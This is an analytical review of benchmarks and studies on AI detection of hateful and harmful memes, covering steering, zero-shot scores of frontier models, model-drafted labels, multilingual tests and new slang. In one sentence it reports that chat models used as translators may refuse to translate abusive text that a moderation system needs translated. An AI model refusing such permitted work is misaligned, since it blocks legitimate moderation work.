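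The best evidence on whether such training generalizes comes from text. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on some of HateCheck's tests and evaluated it on others. It improved on functions and target groups that it had not seen in training, so it learned more than the specific sentences it was trained on. But when the researchers held out a whole class of functions, it did not improve on that class, and models first trained on real tweets became worse at classifying such tweets. In one example, the probability that a model assigned to a hateful tweet being hateful fell from 98% to 0.2% after the extra training. Their later study, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), found that mixing ordinary data into the training prevented much of this damage on other language tasks.

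The same experiment on FBHM would train the vectors on four families of functions and test them on the fifth. It would need some new memes, because leaving out the harmless contrasts would also remove most of the harmless examples from training. Ideally, every function would have hateful and harmless versions, so that recognizing a meme's format would not be enough to classify it. Steering probably brought out real abilities in Qwen3-VL and also taught it which formats are labeled hateful in FBHM. Without such a test, how much of the 27-point gain comes from each is unknown.

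Some signs suggest that the steered model's harmless verdicts are fragile. As in their earlier study, the researchers hid parts of memes, here testing 200 memes on a steered Qwen3-VL that had already been fine-tuned on MAMI. This time they included correct verdicts, which makes the results much easier to interpret.

| Model's verdict | Correct verdicts that changed | Wrong verdicts that changed |
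|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 8 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Harmless | 27 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model misses hateful memes because it combines picture and text wrongly, since hiding part of either often corrected the verdict. But hiding part of a meme also changed more than half of the model's correct "harmless" verdicts. Much of the effect may therefore reflect how easily the model switches from "harmless" to "hateful", regardless of why it first answered "harmless".

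### Memes written by researchers

Controlling FBHM's contents let the researchers compare targets, but it also made the memes less like those on a platform. The same four people designed the functions, selected the templates, and made and labelled the memes. They based the functions partly on HateCheck, which drew on interviews with people who work on online hate, but they don't report any such interviews about memes. Their high agreement on labels shows that they applied their rules consistently, but members of the target groups or a platform's moderators might label the memes differently. This matters most for the memes that use irony, which HateCheck avoids.

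Every joke also needed ten versions, and a template qualified only if it worked for all its intended targets. The collection therefore probably has few stereotypes that make sense for just one group, which include some of the most common hate. FBHM has as many memes attacking men and White people as Jews and transgender people, while real hate is spread unevenly over groups. Equal numbers make the comparison fair, but a platform would have to weight the results by how often each group is attacked.

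Researchers could check the FBHM results against real memes by collecting hateful and harmless examples from a platform, sorting them by FBHM's functions, and seeing whether models struggle with the same ones. The weakness with irregular lettering would be worth fixing if it caused many false positives there too, but it would matter little in practice if such lettering hardly ever appeared. FBHM is a fixed set of English memes, and people who want to evade moderation can keep inventing new disguises, so the new collection would need regular updates.

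## Four leading models of spring 2026 on COVID-19 memes

Most of the zero-shot models in the earlier tests were small or already old when the results came out. In the appendix to *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (September 2026), Sharma and Patil had four of that spring's most capable models classify 354 memes about COVID-19 as harmful or harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 got 78.8% right, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 61.8%. Calling every meme harmless would have scored 65.0%. MemePIVOT, the researchers' own much smaller model, reached 88.0% after training on memes from the same collection.

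### The memes and the prompt

The memes are the test set of HarMeme, which other papers also call Harm-C. Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues collected 3,544 real memes for *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (2021), using web searches such as "Wuhan Virus Memes" and "Work From Home Memes". They rejected memes with cartoons or unreadable text, so the set is cleaner than a social media feed. Annotators labelled each meme very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. The test set has 21 very harmful, 103 partially harmful and 230 harmless memes, and most researchers merge the two harmful classes into one class of 124.

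Sharma and Patil chose their four models in April 2026 from the leaderboard of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects. They took the strongest model of each family and used its high reasoning setting, except for GPT-5.5, which had done better on MMMU-Pro with medium reasoning. They gave each model the picture and the meme's text, and instructed it to output only 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. In the prompt, they described harmful content as "content that causes harm or has the potential to cause harm", and added that it might relate to COVID-19 and target individuals, groups or society. This description is close to circular, and it leaves it to the model whether to classify a joke about a politician as harmful.

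### What the scores imply about the errors

Sharma and Patil report accuracy and AUROC but not how many memes of each kind the models flagged. But since AUROC for yes-or-no answers is just the average of the two classes' recall, the two scores together determine these counts. Let *h* be the number of harmful memes it flags and *f* the number of harmless ones. Then

accuracy = (*h* + 230 − *f*) / 354

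AUROC = ½ [*h*/124 + (230 − *f*)/230]

GPT-5.5's accuracy of 0.6949 means 246 correct answers, so *h* − *f* = 16. Its AUROC of 0.6073 then gives *h* = 39 and *f* = 23. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation, not from the paper.

| System | Accuracy | AUROC | Harmful memes flagged, of 124 | Harmless memes flagged, of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 65.0% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
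| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.778 | 92 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 0.607 | 39 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 0.584 | 31 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 0.520 | about 24 | about 35 |
| MemePIVOT, trained on HarMeme | 88.0% | 0.929 | about 109 | about 27 |

The derivation assumes that the AUROCs were computed from answers of 0 and 1. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, whole-number counts of memes reproduce both published scores to four decimal places. Each match would have had only about a 5% chance of occurring by accident, so three matches are good evidence for the assumption. Sharma and Patil's earlier paper, *MemeTAG*, provides another check because it tested Claude 3 Haiku on the same 354 memes and also reported F1. The model's accuracy and AUROC imply that it flagged 79 harmful and 61 harmless memes, which would give an F1 of 59.85%, matching the published figure.

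Kimi's counts are approximate because its accuracy doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 354. Some of its answers may have been missing or unusable.

GPT-5.5 missed 85 harmful memes and wrongly flagged 23 harmless ones, so nearly four fifths of its errors were misses. Gemini's share was slightly higher. Both models still flagged harmful memes more often than harmless ones. GPT-5.5, for example, flagged 31% of the harmful memes and 10% of the harmless ones. Claude's errors were more evenly divided, with 32 misses and 43 false positives. Kimi flagged harmful and harmless memes at almost the same rate, about 19% and 15%, and did worse than a program that never flags anything.

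### A different idea of harm

The misses could mean that the models didn't understand the memes, or that they understood them but didn't consider them harmful.

HarMeme's definition of harm is very broad. Besides damage to somebody's public image, Pramanick and colleagues' guidelines include mocking a person or an idea, political satire, and exposing somebody's faults, even if the claims are true. One of their examples likens news organizations such as CNN to China and suggests that they practise censorship. The annotators labelled it harmful, though Pramanick and colleagues say it is neither hateful nor offensive. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, a meme that is "somewhat harmful to Joe Biden in the context of an election". A model that applies the everyday meaning of "harmful" would probably label both memes harmless, as a platform that permits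 jokes about politicians and broadcasters would want.

A stricter standard can greatly lower the score. Suppose a model understood every meme perfectly but flagged only the 21 that the annotators called very harmful. Its accuracy would be 70.9% and its AUROC 0.585, close to the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. But GPT-5.5 also flagged 23 harmless memes, and such a model would flag none, so strictness can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 must have used a rule that differs from the annotators' in other ways, misread some memes, or both.

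People also had trouble with this definition. HarMeme's annotators had the guidelines before a practice round on 200 memes, but pairs of them agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 to 0.34, which rose to 0.67 to 0.75 in the final round. Calculated from the counts above, kappa with HarMeme's labels is 0.19 for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-5.5 and 0.54 for Claude. The comparison is loose because the annotators chose among three labels and the models between two, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini agreed with the labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other before practising. The definition can be learned, since another group of experts later labelled the test set with 90.7% accuracy.

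The scores of weaker models also suggest that understanding is not the main problem. With a similar prompt in *MemeTAG*, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, got 70.1% and GPT-4o got 72.6%, both higher than GPT-5.5. It seems unlikely that Haiku understands memes better than GPT-5.5, given how badly it did on Facebook's memes. But Haiku flagged far more memes than GPT-5.5, which suits a dataset that counts mockery as harm.

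*SyRHM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six open VLMs on the same memes and reported balanced accuracy, which equals AUROC for yes-or-no answers. The same kind of derivation gives the counts for three of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Harmful memes flagged, of 124 | Harmless memes flagged, of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.2% | 54.0% | 12 | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.9% | 54.0% | 113 | 191 |
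| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.4% | 69.8% | 109 | 111 |

Qwen flagged almost no memes as harmful and LLaVA flagged almost all of them, yet their balanced accuracies are the same. InternVL, with only eight billion parameters, has a higher balanced accuracy than GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but its accuracy is lower than it would be if it flagged nothing. Because the models gave yes-or-no answers, both measures depend heavily on how readily a model flags a meme, and neither shows how well the model could rank the memes from most to least harmful.

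The choice of dataset also matters. *PrismAgent* (Ding, Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared zero-shot GPT-4o with MOMENTA, a 2021 detector trained on each dataset. GPT-4o scored higher on Facebook's Hateful Memes (68.8% to 61.3%) and on the misogynous memes of MAMI (81.0% to 72.1%), but lower on HarMeme (67.5% to 83.3%). Hate and misogyny have fairly settled meanings, so a model can apply them without seeing examples, but it needs to know the HarMeme annotators' conventions to apply "harm" as they did.

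A more direct test would be to ask the models whom each meme mocks and how, before asking for a verdict. If GPT-5.5 described a missed meme correctly and still called it harmless, the definition would be the problem. Sharma and Patil's prompt allowed only the digit as output, so their results can't show whether this happened with any individual meme. The prompt could also include the annotators' full guidelines, as platforms can do with their own rules.

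### Comparing the models with a trained detector

MemePIVOT's AUROC of 0.929 is not comparable with the figures for the four large models. MemePIVOT gives each of the 354 memes a probability, so its AUROC measures how well it ranks them all. The large models answer only 0 or 1, which leaves many memes tied and usually lowers the AUROC, even if the model could have ranked them well.

MemePIVOT's accuracy and F1 allow a fairer comparison, because they imply that it flagged about 109 harmful and 27 harmless memes at its usual threshold. If it had reported only those verdicts, its AUROC would have been about 0.88. That is still well above Claude's 0.778, but the gap is about a third smaller than it first appears.

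The rest of the gap reflects what MemePIVOT learned from HarMeme's 3,013 training memes, including the annotators' idea of harm. A detector can also learn from them to guess harm from a meme's subject. Pramanick and colleagues found that VisualBERT, their best model, had labeled a harmless meme very harmful largely because it showed Donald Trump's face. Many memes in the collection show Trump, and most of those are harmful. The words "trump", "president" and "obama" are also typical of the partially harmful class, while "home" and "work" are typical of the harmless one. Guessing from the subject would help on this test set but might not help on memes about another subject, and MemePIVOT did transfer poorly from PrideMM to Facebook's memes.

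The four large models had no such training, although HarMeme has been public since 2021 and they may have seen some of its memes and labels in pretraining. Their low scores suggest that any such exposure didn't help most of them much, but it is harder to rule out that it helped Claude.

### How much one prompt and 354 memes can show

With 354 memes, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of about 70% is nearly 5 percentage points either way. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by four correct answers, which is too small a gap to rank them. GPT-5.5's advantage over flagging nothing is also uncertain, since it gained 39 correct answers and lost 23 compared with that baseline. Claude got 33 more correct answers than GPT-5.5, a lead that is unlikely to be due to the choice of memes in the test.

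The gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 could still be an accident of the prompt. Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on these memes, with a different prompt, and judging by their scores, it flagged 44 of the 124 harmful ones. In *MemeTAG* it flagged nearly 90. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but wording alone had changed the results of older models just as much. Claude may have interpreted "potential to cause harm" more broadly than GPT-5.5 did. A prompt that said explicitly that mockery counts as harm could narrow the gap or reverse it.

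With this prompt, three of the four models were poor substitutes for HarMeme's annotators, and all four did worse than a detector trained on the annotators' labels. The test doesn't show how the models rank as moderators in general.

### MemeCF and labels drafted by GPT-5.5

The same paper introduces MemeCF, a benchmark of 9,895 memes for three separate tasks: detecting hate, harm and sarcasm. Sharma and Patil took the memes from six existing datasets and looked for ones in which a small detail decides the label. For each meme, GPT-5.5 drafted a label, named the decisive detail and proposed a change that would reverse the label. One harmless meme shows Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings* clutching a roll of toilet paper, and replacing the roll with a swastika would make the meme harmful. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged the drafts, and the researchers kept only those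 with a confidence of at least 0.9. Finally, people reviewed the remaining drafts.

The researchers tested four small VLMs zero-shot. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Hate | Harm | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 55.2% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.6% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 66.7% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.8% | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.4% | 62.7% | 61.2% |
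| MemePIVOT, trained on each task | 71.4% | 86.9% | 79.2% |

The best zero-shot model came within a point of the trained one on hate but was 24 points behind on harm. This fits the explanation that "harm" is hard to apply without examples. The labels can be unusual, as the published examples show. One meme is labeled harmful because a figure made of matchsticks is kicking a cigarette, which was annotated as a reference to smoking, although the joke could just as well be against smoking. Another is labeled harmful for mentioning "molly", a drug. A small model could understand both memes and still classify them as harmless.

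The gap may also be partly due to where the memes came from. About two thirds of the harm memes come from one source dataset and the rest from HarMeme. If the share of harmful memes differs between the two, a trained model can score higher by recognizing a meme's source. Sharma and Patil don't report these shares.

MemeCF would be a poor test for GPT-5.5 or the models that judged its drafts, because these models helped choose the test's labels. The filter also removed memes for which the judging models gave uncertain answers or answers that differed from GPT-5.5's, and those may include the hardest ones. Human review can correct wrong labels but can't restore the removed memes.

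In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) also used models to draft labels for 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo, then had three people vote on the labels. They tested several models on these memes, including Gemini 3 and GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-VL-8B had the best overall score. Giving the models the text of the post in which a meme appeared lowered accuracy, even though the labels took that text into account. In one example, a meme that looks harmless alone becomes an attack on people with a health condition when read with its post.

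### Later results and retrieved rules

AI companies have released stronger models since the spring, and these may do better on HarMeme. The most recent comparable results, from October 2026, still use GPT-5.5. Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MemeLogos*, tested it zero-shot on MemeMind, another collection of harmful and harmless memes, where it had 87% precision and 57% recall. Qwen3.6-plus, a large Alibaba model, had 92% precision and 51% recall. Both models again missed many harmful memes and flagged few harmless ones, so this pattern is not limited to HarMeme or to Sharma and Patil's prompt.

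Gu and colleagues also report one of the year's best results for a model with unchanged weights. They had a larger model describe what each of MemeMind's labelled training memes shows, along with its rhetorical device, target and effect. A program grouped similar memes, and the larger model wrote a general rule for each group, producing 2,541 rules. To judge a new meme, the small Qwen3-VL-8B first interprets it without help. It then reconsiders its interpretation using up to three rules that suggest the meme is harmful and three that suggest it is not, and gives a verdict.

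This raised Qwen's accuracy on MemeMind from 73.2% to 87.0%, above the 82.5% of the best existing detector trained on that dataset. On PrideMM, the same rules raised it from 64.7% to 77.5%, just below the 78.1% of the best detector trained on PrideMM. The method is not zero-shot on MemeMind, since the rules come from its labels, but it used no labelled examples from PrideMM. Most trained detectors transfer far less well to a new dataset.

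The result also fits the idea that models often lack the annotators' standard rather than the ability to read memes. But rules alone were not enough. When Gu and colleagues kept the rules but removed the separate interpretation and the step of weighing the rules against it, accuracy on MemeMind fell to 64.6%, lower than with no rules.

### Tokens and labour per meme

Sharma and Patil argue that large models are too expensive for internet-scale moderation. They report token counts but no prices. Dividing their token totals by 354 gives the average number of tokens per meme.

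| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 237 | 34 | 271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 196 | 115 | 311 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 224 | 845 | 1,069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 974 | 409 | 1,384 |

The visible answer is a single digit, so nearly all the output must be reasoning. More reasoning didn't bring better results here. Claude used the fewest output tokens and was the most accurate, while Kimi used about 25 times as many and was the least accurate.

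At a hypothetical flat price of $5 per million tokens, a million memes would cost about $1,400 with Claude and $6,900 with Gemini. Real prices are usually higher for output than for input, which would make Kimi's long reasoning relatively more expensive. These costs would be prohibitive for a platform that checked billions of posts a day, but not for one that sent only doubtful posts to the model. The researchers' word "infeasible" is therefore too strong without a figure for how many memes need checking.

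A trained detector costs much less to run, and the researchers trained theirs on a single modest graphics card, but it needs labelled memes. HarMeme's annotators spent an average of 8.5 minutes on a meme, and three labelled each one, so the 3,013 training memes took roughly 1,300 hours. A platform would have to pay for some of that work again whenever it changed its definition of harm or its users moved on to a new subject.

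## Memes from six languages

Zero-shot models are especially attractive outside English because a platform that operates worldwide would otherwise need labelled memes in every language its users post in. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested such models on Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish memes. They conclude in the abstract that prompts in the memes' own language and labelled examples "significantly enhance detection", and that translating first makes it worse. The scores support only part of this, because without examples, native-language prompts lowered the average score of five of the seven general models.

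### Datasets, prompts and scores

Wang and colleagues took the memes from six existing datasets, choosing ones they considered native to each online culture. The Arabic memes centre on regional political propaganda and religious symbols, the Bengali memes on local political humour that often mixes languages, and the Spanish memes on abuse in Mexico, including machismo and classism. The English memes come from Facebook's benchmark. The German memes are probably not native, since Wang and colleagues credit them to *Multi3Hate* (2024), a dataset of memes from a mainly English-language site with translated text.

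Each general model classified the memes under four prompts, written in English or the native language and containing either no examples or one example per label. Two native speakers of each language together chose memes they considered typical as examples, and each example came with a written reason for its label. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the models on the prompts without examples. An arrow marks the change from the English to the native-language prompt.

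| Memes | Labelled hateful | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.0% | 0.756 → 0.765 | 0.655 → 0.316 | 0.651 → 0.557 | 0.539 → 0.481 |
| Bengali | 37.3% | 0.610 → 0.607 | 0.654 → 0.604 | 0.541 → 0.578 | 0.518 → 0.435 |
| English | 36.0% | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.574 | 0.650 |
| German | 58.1% | 0.635 → 0.708 | 0.513 → 0.490 | 0.367 → 0.521 | 0.316 → 0.435 |
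| Italian | 50.0% | 0.676 → 0.592 | 0.700 → 0.737 | 0.733 → 0.628 | 0.618 → 0.604 |
| Spanish | 17.1% | 0.651 → 0.706 | 0.560 → 0.524 | 0.475 → 0.434 | 0.492 → 0.344 |

Some of these changes come from very few memes. The German dataset has only 179, and the models' error rates suggest that the test used 19 of them. Nearly all the false positive and false negative rates are multiples of one eighth and one eleventh, respectively, as expected with 8 harmless and 11 hateful memes. Those counts also reproduce most of the German scores in the table. If the counts are right, Gemini's score rose from 0.635 to 0.708 because it stopped flagging one harmless meme. The same calculation gives 100 test memes for Italian, where Gemini's fall from 0.676 to 0.592 amounts to seven more errors.

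### Native-language prompts

Averaging over the five languages other than English separates the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of the examples.

| Model | English prompt, no examples | Native prompt, no examples | English prompt, one per label | Native prompt, one per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.665 | 0.676 | 0.664 | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.616 | 0.534 | 0.643 | 0.641 |
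| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.648 | 0.601 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.496 | 0.460 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.304 | 0.389 | 0.582 | 0.594 |
| CogVLM2, English version | 0.483 | 0.268 | 0.546 | 0.535 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 0.469 | 0.235 | 0.414 | 0.525 |

The abstract's claim is true of native-language prompts and examples together, since every model did better with both than with an English prompt and no examples. But most of the improvement came from the examples. When the prompt contained examples, switching it from English to the native language helped four models and hurt three, mostly by small amounts. Without examples, the switch helped only Gemini, by about 0.01, and InstructBLIP, which had been doing very badly.

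The two CogVLM2 models did worst with native prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the Chinese version's collapse to a lack of visual features that generalize across cultures. But the memes were the same under both prompts, and the model scored twice as high when the instructions were in English. Both versions scored exactly 0.342 on the Italian memes, which is what a model would get by calling all 100 hateful. The likelier explanation is that they couldn't follow the instructions. (The error rates listed for these two models don't fit their scores, so their results need some caution.)

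GPT-4o-mini's drop in macro-F1 on Arabic memes, from 0.655 to 0.316, is harder to explain. With the Arabic prompt, it flagged 57% of the harmless memes, up from 22%, and missed 7% of the hateful ones, down from 14%. These rates imply a macro-F1 of 0.42 to 0.46, depending on how many of the test memes were hateful, so the published 0.316 may be too low, though the model still got much worse. Gemini stayed near 0.76 but missed about half of the hateful Arabic memes under either prompt.

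Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's safety training centres on English, and that sensitive words in a native-language setting make it flag too many memes. This doesn't fit the other languages well, since with native prompts the model flagged fewer harmless memes in Italian (6%, down from 25%) and Spanish (11%, down from 17%), and about as many in Bengali. Poor wording of the Arabic prompt could also have caused the problem, since rewording an English prompt had changed one LLaVA model's score by 25 points. Checking this would require testing several Arabic versions of the prompt.

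Newer models seem less sensitive to language. *AHA-Memes* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 Arabic memes, asking for a label alone, for reasoning in English, or for reasoning in Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.711, 0.709 and 0.726 respectively, GPT-5 scored 0.628, 0.642 and 0.647, and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at about 0.50. Scores varied far more with the model than with the language. *Multi3Hate* also found no meaningful difference between English and native-language prompts.

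Adding labelled examples to the prompt doesn't always help. A single labelled meme lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the *AHA-Memes* test from 0.643 to between 0.547 and 0.579, depending on how Kmainasi and colleagues chose it. Five memes similar to the one being classified raised the score to 0.708, but five random ones raised it only to 0.648. Wang and colleagues' results may differ partly because their examples showed the model every label, while a single example shows only one of the two. They also measured their gains with one fixed set of examples per language, and they acknowledge that another set might have worked less well.

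### Translating the caption first

Many moderation systems translate posts into English before judging them. Wang and colleagues imitated this by running each caption through Google Translate and leaving the image unchanged. They report that translating the captions lowered every model's F1.

One of their examples is an Arabic meme about a couple's argument, in which someone complains, roughly, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would take this as harmless exaggeration, like saying that a bad relationship put you off dating. The Arabic verb is weaker than "hate", but the English translation combines "hate" with a protected group, and a model flagged it. Translation can also cause models to miss hateful content. Wang and colleagues found that translation often turned Bengali sarcasm into bland statements, and that it turned references in Arabic dialect into neutral phrases.

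Wang and colleagues plot F1 for each pair of languages but give no average loss. To measure the loss of meaning separately, they had two native speakers rate 50 translated captions per language pair on a four-level scale, with 4 the best. For translations into English, the average ratings for meaning were 4.00 from German, 3.75 from Arabic, 3.11 from Italian, 3.00 from Bengali and 2.89 from Spanish. They conclude that the translations were linguistically correct but preserved meaning less reliably. The ratings hardly support this, because correctness and meaning were rated the same in every language except Italian, where correctness got 3.22.

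Lost meaning also can't explain why scores fell for German, whose translations got perfect ratings. The test's design may be part of the cause. A meme's words are usually in the picture, so a model judging a translated Arabic meme received the original Arabic in the image and an English version in the prompt. The two could conflict, and a model that reads Arabic well didn't need the translation. The test is therefore weak evidence about systems that give the model only the translation.

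For text posts, good evidence favours translating. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested this on toxic comments in 17 languages. Translating into English and using an English classifier beat the best available classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages when that classifier had not been trained on the same kind of posts. When it had, translation did better in three of seven languages. Translation also helped a zero-shot language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in six of seven languages with little text on the web. Classifiers gained more when the translation was better.

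These results are compatible with the harmless Arabic complaint. Translation loses some meaning, but it is still worthwhile if the model handles the original language badly enough. A strong VLM that handles the original well has less to gain. A chat model used as the translator may also refuse to translate abuse, which a moderation system needs it to do. In *Translate, then Detect*, further training on translation data reduced refusals in every language.

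### General and specialised models

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned two specialised detectors, PromptHate and Pro-Cap, on each of the six datasets and tested them on the others. PromptHate transferred well between some related languages, such as Spanish to Italian, but scored much lower between distant ones. The general models scored more evenly across languages and higher on average. The best specialised detectors beat them only in a few transfers between similar languages.

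The result is useful for a platform that can't train a detector for every language, but it doesn't show that language alone causes the collapse. Detectors had often failed to transfer even between English datasets with different topics and labelling rules.

Training still helps when the training and test memes are in the same language. Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,500 Arabic memes, which raised its score from 0.643 to 0.768. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.711 zero-shot, and MARBERTv2, an Arabic language model that they trained only on the memes' text, scored 0.709. Wang and colleagues recommend combining small local detectors with a large general model, which seems sensible, though they didn't test this.

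### Testing for Western bias

Wang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the models converge on Western safety norms. There is little sign in the English-prompt scores that this makes the models worse at judging non-Western memes. Gemini scored 0.756 on Arabic memes and 0.650 on English ones, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.65 on Arabic, Bengali and English. Three of the four models in the first table did worst on German, although 19 memes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

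The scores aren't comparable across languages. Suppose a model caught 80% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones in every language. Its macro-F1 would be 0.80 on the Italian dataset, where half the memes are hateful, and 0.69 on the Arabic one, where 13% are, entirely because of the difference in prevalence. The Spanish dataset also has a third label, "inappropriate content", which covers another 20.9% of its memes. Random guessing among the three labels scores about 0.31 there, compared with 0.50 between two labels on the Italian dataset.

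A dataset's origin can also affect its scores. Kmainasi and colleagues trace the Arabic memes to a collection that some of the same researchers had built to study propaganda and later relabelled for hate. A model could do well on propaganda and badly on everyday Arabic jokes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.756 on that collection, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.499 on *AHA-Memes*, which is also Arabic. Some of the difference probably comes from the memes rather than the models.

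A better test of bias would keep the memes the same and change only the people who label them. *Multi3Hate* did this by having annotators from five countries label 300 memes, each with versions in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. On average, the labels from any two countries matched on 74% of the memes, but the American and Indian labels matched on only 67%. Because of this concept shift between countries, a model that reproduced the American labels perfectly would be wrong on 33% of the memes when scored against the Indian labels.

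The models in that study matched the American labels best in 42 of 50 settings, compared with an expected 10 if all five countries had been equally likely to come first. This result is much stronger evidence of a Western, or at least American, leaning than the scores on six unrelated datasets. However, the choice of memes may have contributed, because they came from a mainly English-language site whose jokes and references Americans would know best.

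American annotators also flagged the fewest memes, 51% compared with 63% in China. A model that rarely flags anything will therefore tend to agree with them, whatever cultural norms it reflects. A model that flagged nothing would match 49% of the American labels but only 37% of the Chinese ones. Zero-shot models often flag too few memes. On *AHA-Memes*, GPT-5 detected 28% of the hateful memes and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46%. Kmainasi and colleagues reviewed Gemini's errors and found that it recognized the templates and interpreted the dialects correctly, but mistook implicit attacks on sects, religions or women for humour or satire. Unfamiliarity with the culture might explain these errors, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed to flag most of the harmful English memes about COVID-19.

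The memes that only the American annotators called hateful could help show whether a model applies American norms or just rarely flags memes. It should flag many of them in the first case and few in the second.

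## Language models on new internet slang

Meanings also change within a single language, and a model trained on last year's posts may misread this year's. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested four language models on 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 to 2024. The models explained 58% to 68% of the expressions correctly but scored only 33% to 42% at recognizing possible harm. Professional moderators did about as badly. The models received only text, so misread pictures can't explain their errors.

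### Why a model picks the older meaning

A language model learns what a word means from the text around it in the training data. If a word never appeared there, the model can only guess its meaning from the word's parts and the post that contains it. A familiar word with a new meaning can be more misleading, because the model has seen many examples of the old meaning and few or no examples of the new one. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a benchmark of new Korean words, mentions the Korean version of "TACO trade". TACO stands for "Trump always chickens out", a joke among investors, but a model can mistake it for the food.

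Some slang also has more than one current meaning. In one gaming chat quoted by Mehta and Giunchiglia, players admire a streamer's building skills and one says "let him cook", meaning that he is doing well and should carry on. In another, a player scoffs at an opponent who thinks he can win a one-on-one match. Someone replies "let him cook" with a laugh, skull emoji (a common sign for laughing) follow, and everyone expects the opponent to lose.

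The probability that the phrase is mocking depends on how common that use is and on how well it fits the chat:

P(mocking | chat) = P(mocking) · P(chat | mocking) / [P(mocking) · P(chat | mocking) + P(praise) · P(chat | praise)]

Suppose that 5% of the uses in the training data were mocking and the rest were praise, and that laughter and skulls are ten times as likely around a mocking use. The probability of mockery is then 5 × 10 / (5 × 10 + 95), or 34%, so the model reads the phrase as praise. If mocking uses have since grown to 20%, the correct probability for the same chat is 20 × 10 / (20 × 10 + 80), or 71%. These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but the example helps to distinguish three kinds of failure.

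A model that hasn't learned the slang gives almost no probability to either meaning and favors one about food. A model that has learned both can still misjudge the context, for instance by interpreting the skulls as a threat. A model with outdated knowledge can interpret every clue correctly and still choose praise, because it relies on the old 5%.

### What the Generation Alpha study measured

Mehta, a member of Generation Alpha at a Californian middle school, led the data collection. The expressions came from gaming, social media and video platforms, and focus groups of 24 people aged 11 to 14 helped establish their meanings. For each expression, the researchers used three prompts to ask GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 what it means, how its meaning varies between platforms, and what safety concerns it might raise among young people. Three groups of people did comparable tasks. The table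 shows the scores in percent, from best to worst at recognizing possible harm.

| Group | Basic meaning | Variation with context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 people aged 11 to 14 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |
| 12 moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| 18 parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

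The gap between young people and everyone else is probably smaller than it looks. The young participants saw screenshots of the expressions in use, while the models saw only the expressions. The researchers also scored the models against meanings that Generation Alpha had validated. The focus groups and the test each had 24 participants of the same ages, so the same people may have taken part in both. The comparison between models and adult moderators is more informative, and it provides no evidence that the models were worse at recognizing harm.

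None of the published prompts contains a chat, so the context score measures whether a model can describe how an expression's meaning varies. A model could do this perfectly but still misread a particular conversation. Mehta and Giunchiglia report that the models misinterpreted "let him cook" when players used it mockingly, but these prompts couldn't have tested that. The prompt about harm asks for any potential concern, so a model that flagged every phrase as harmful could score well even though it would be useless for moderation.

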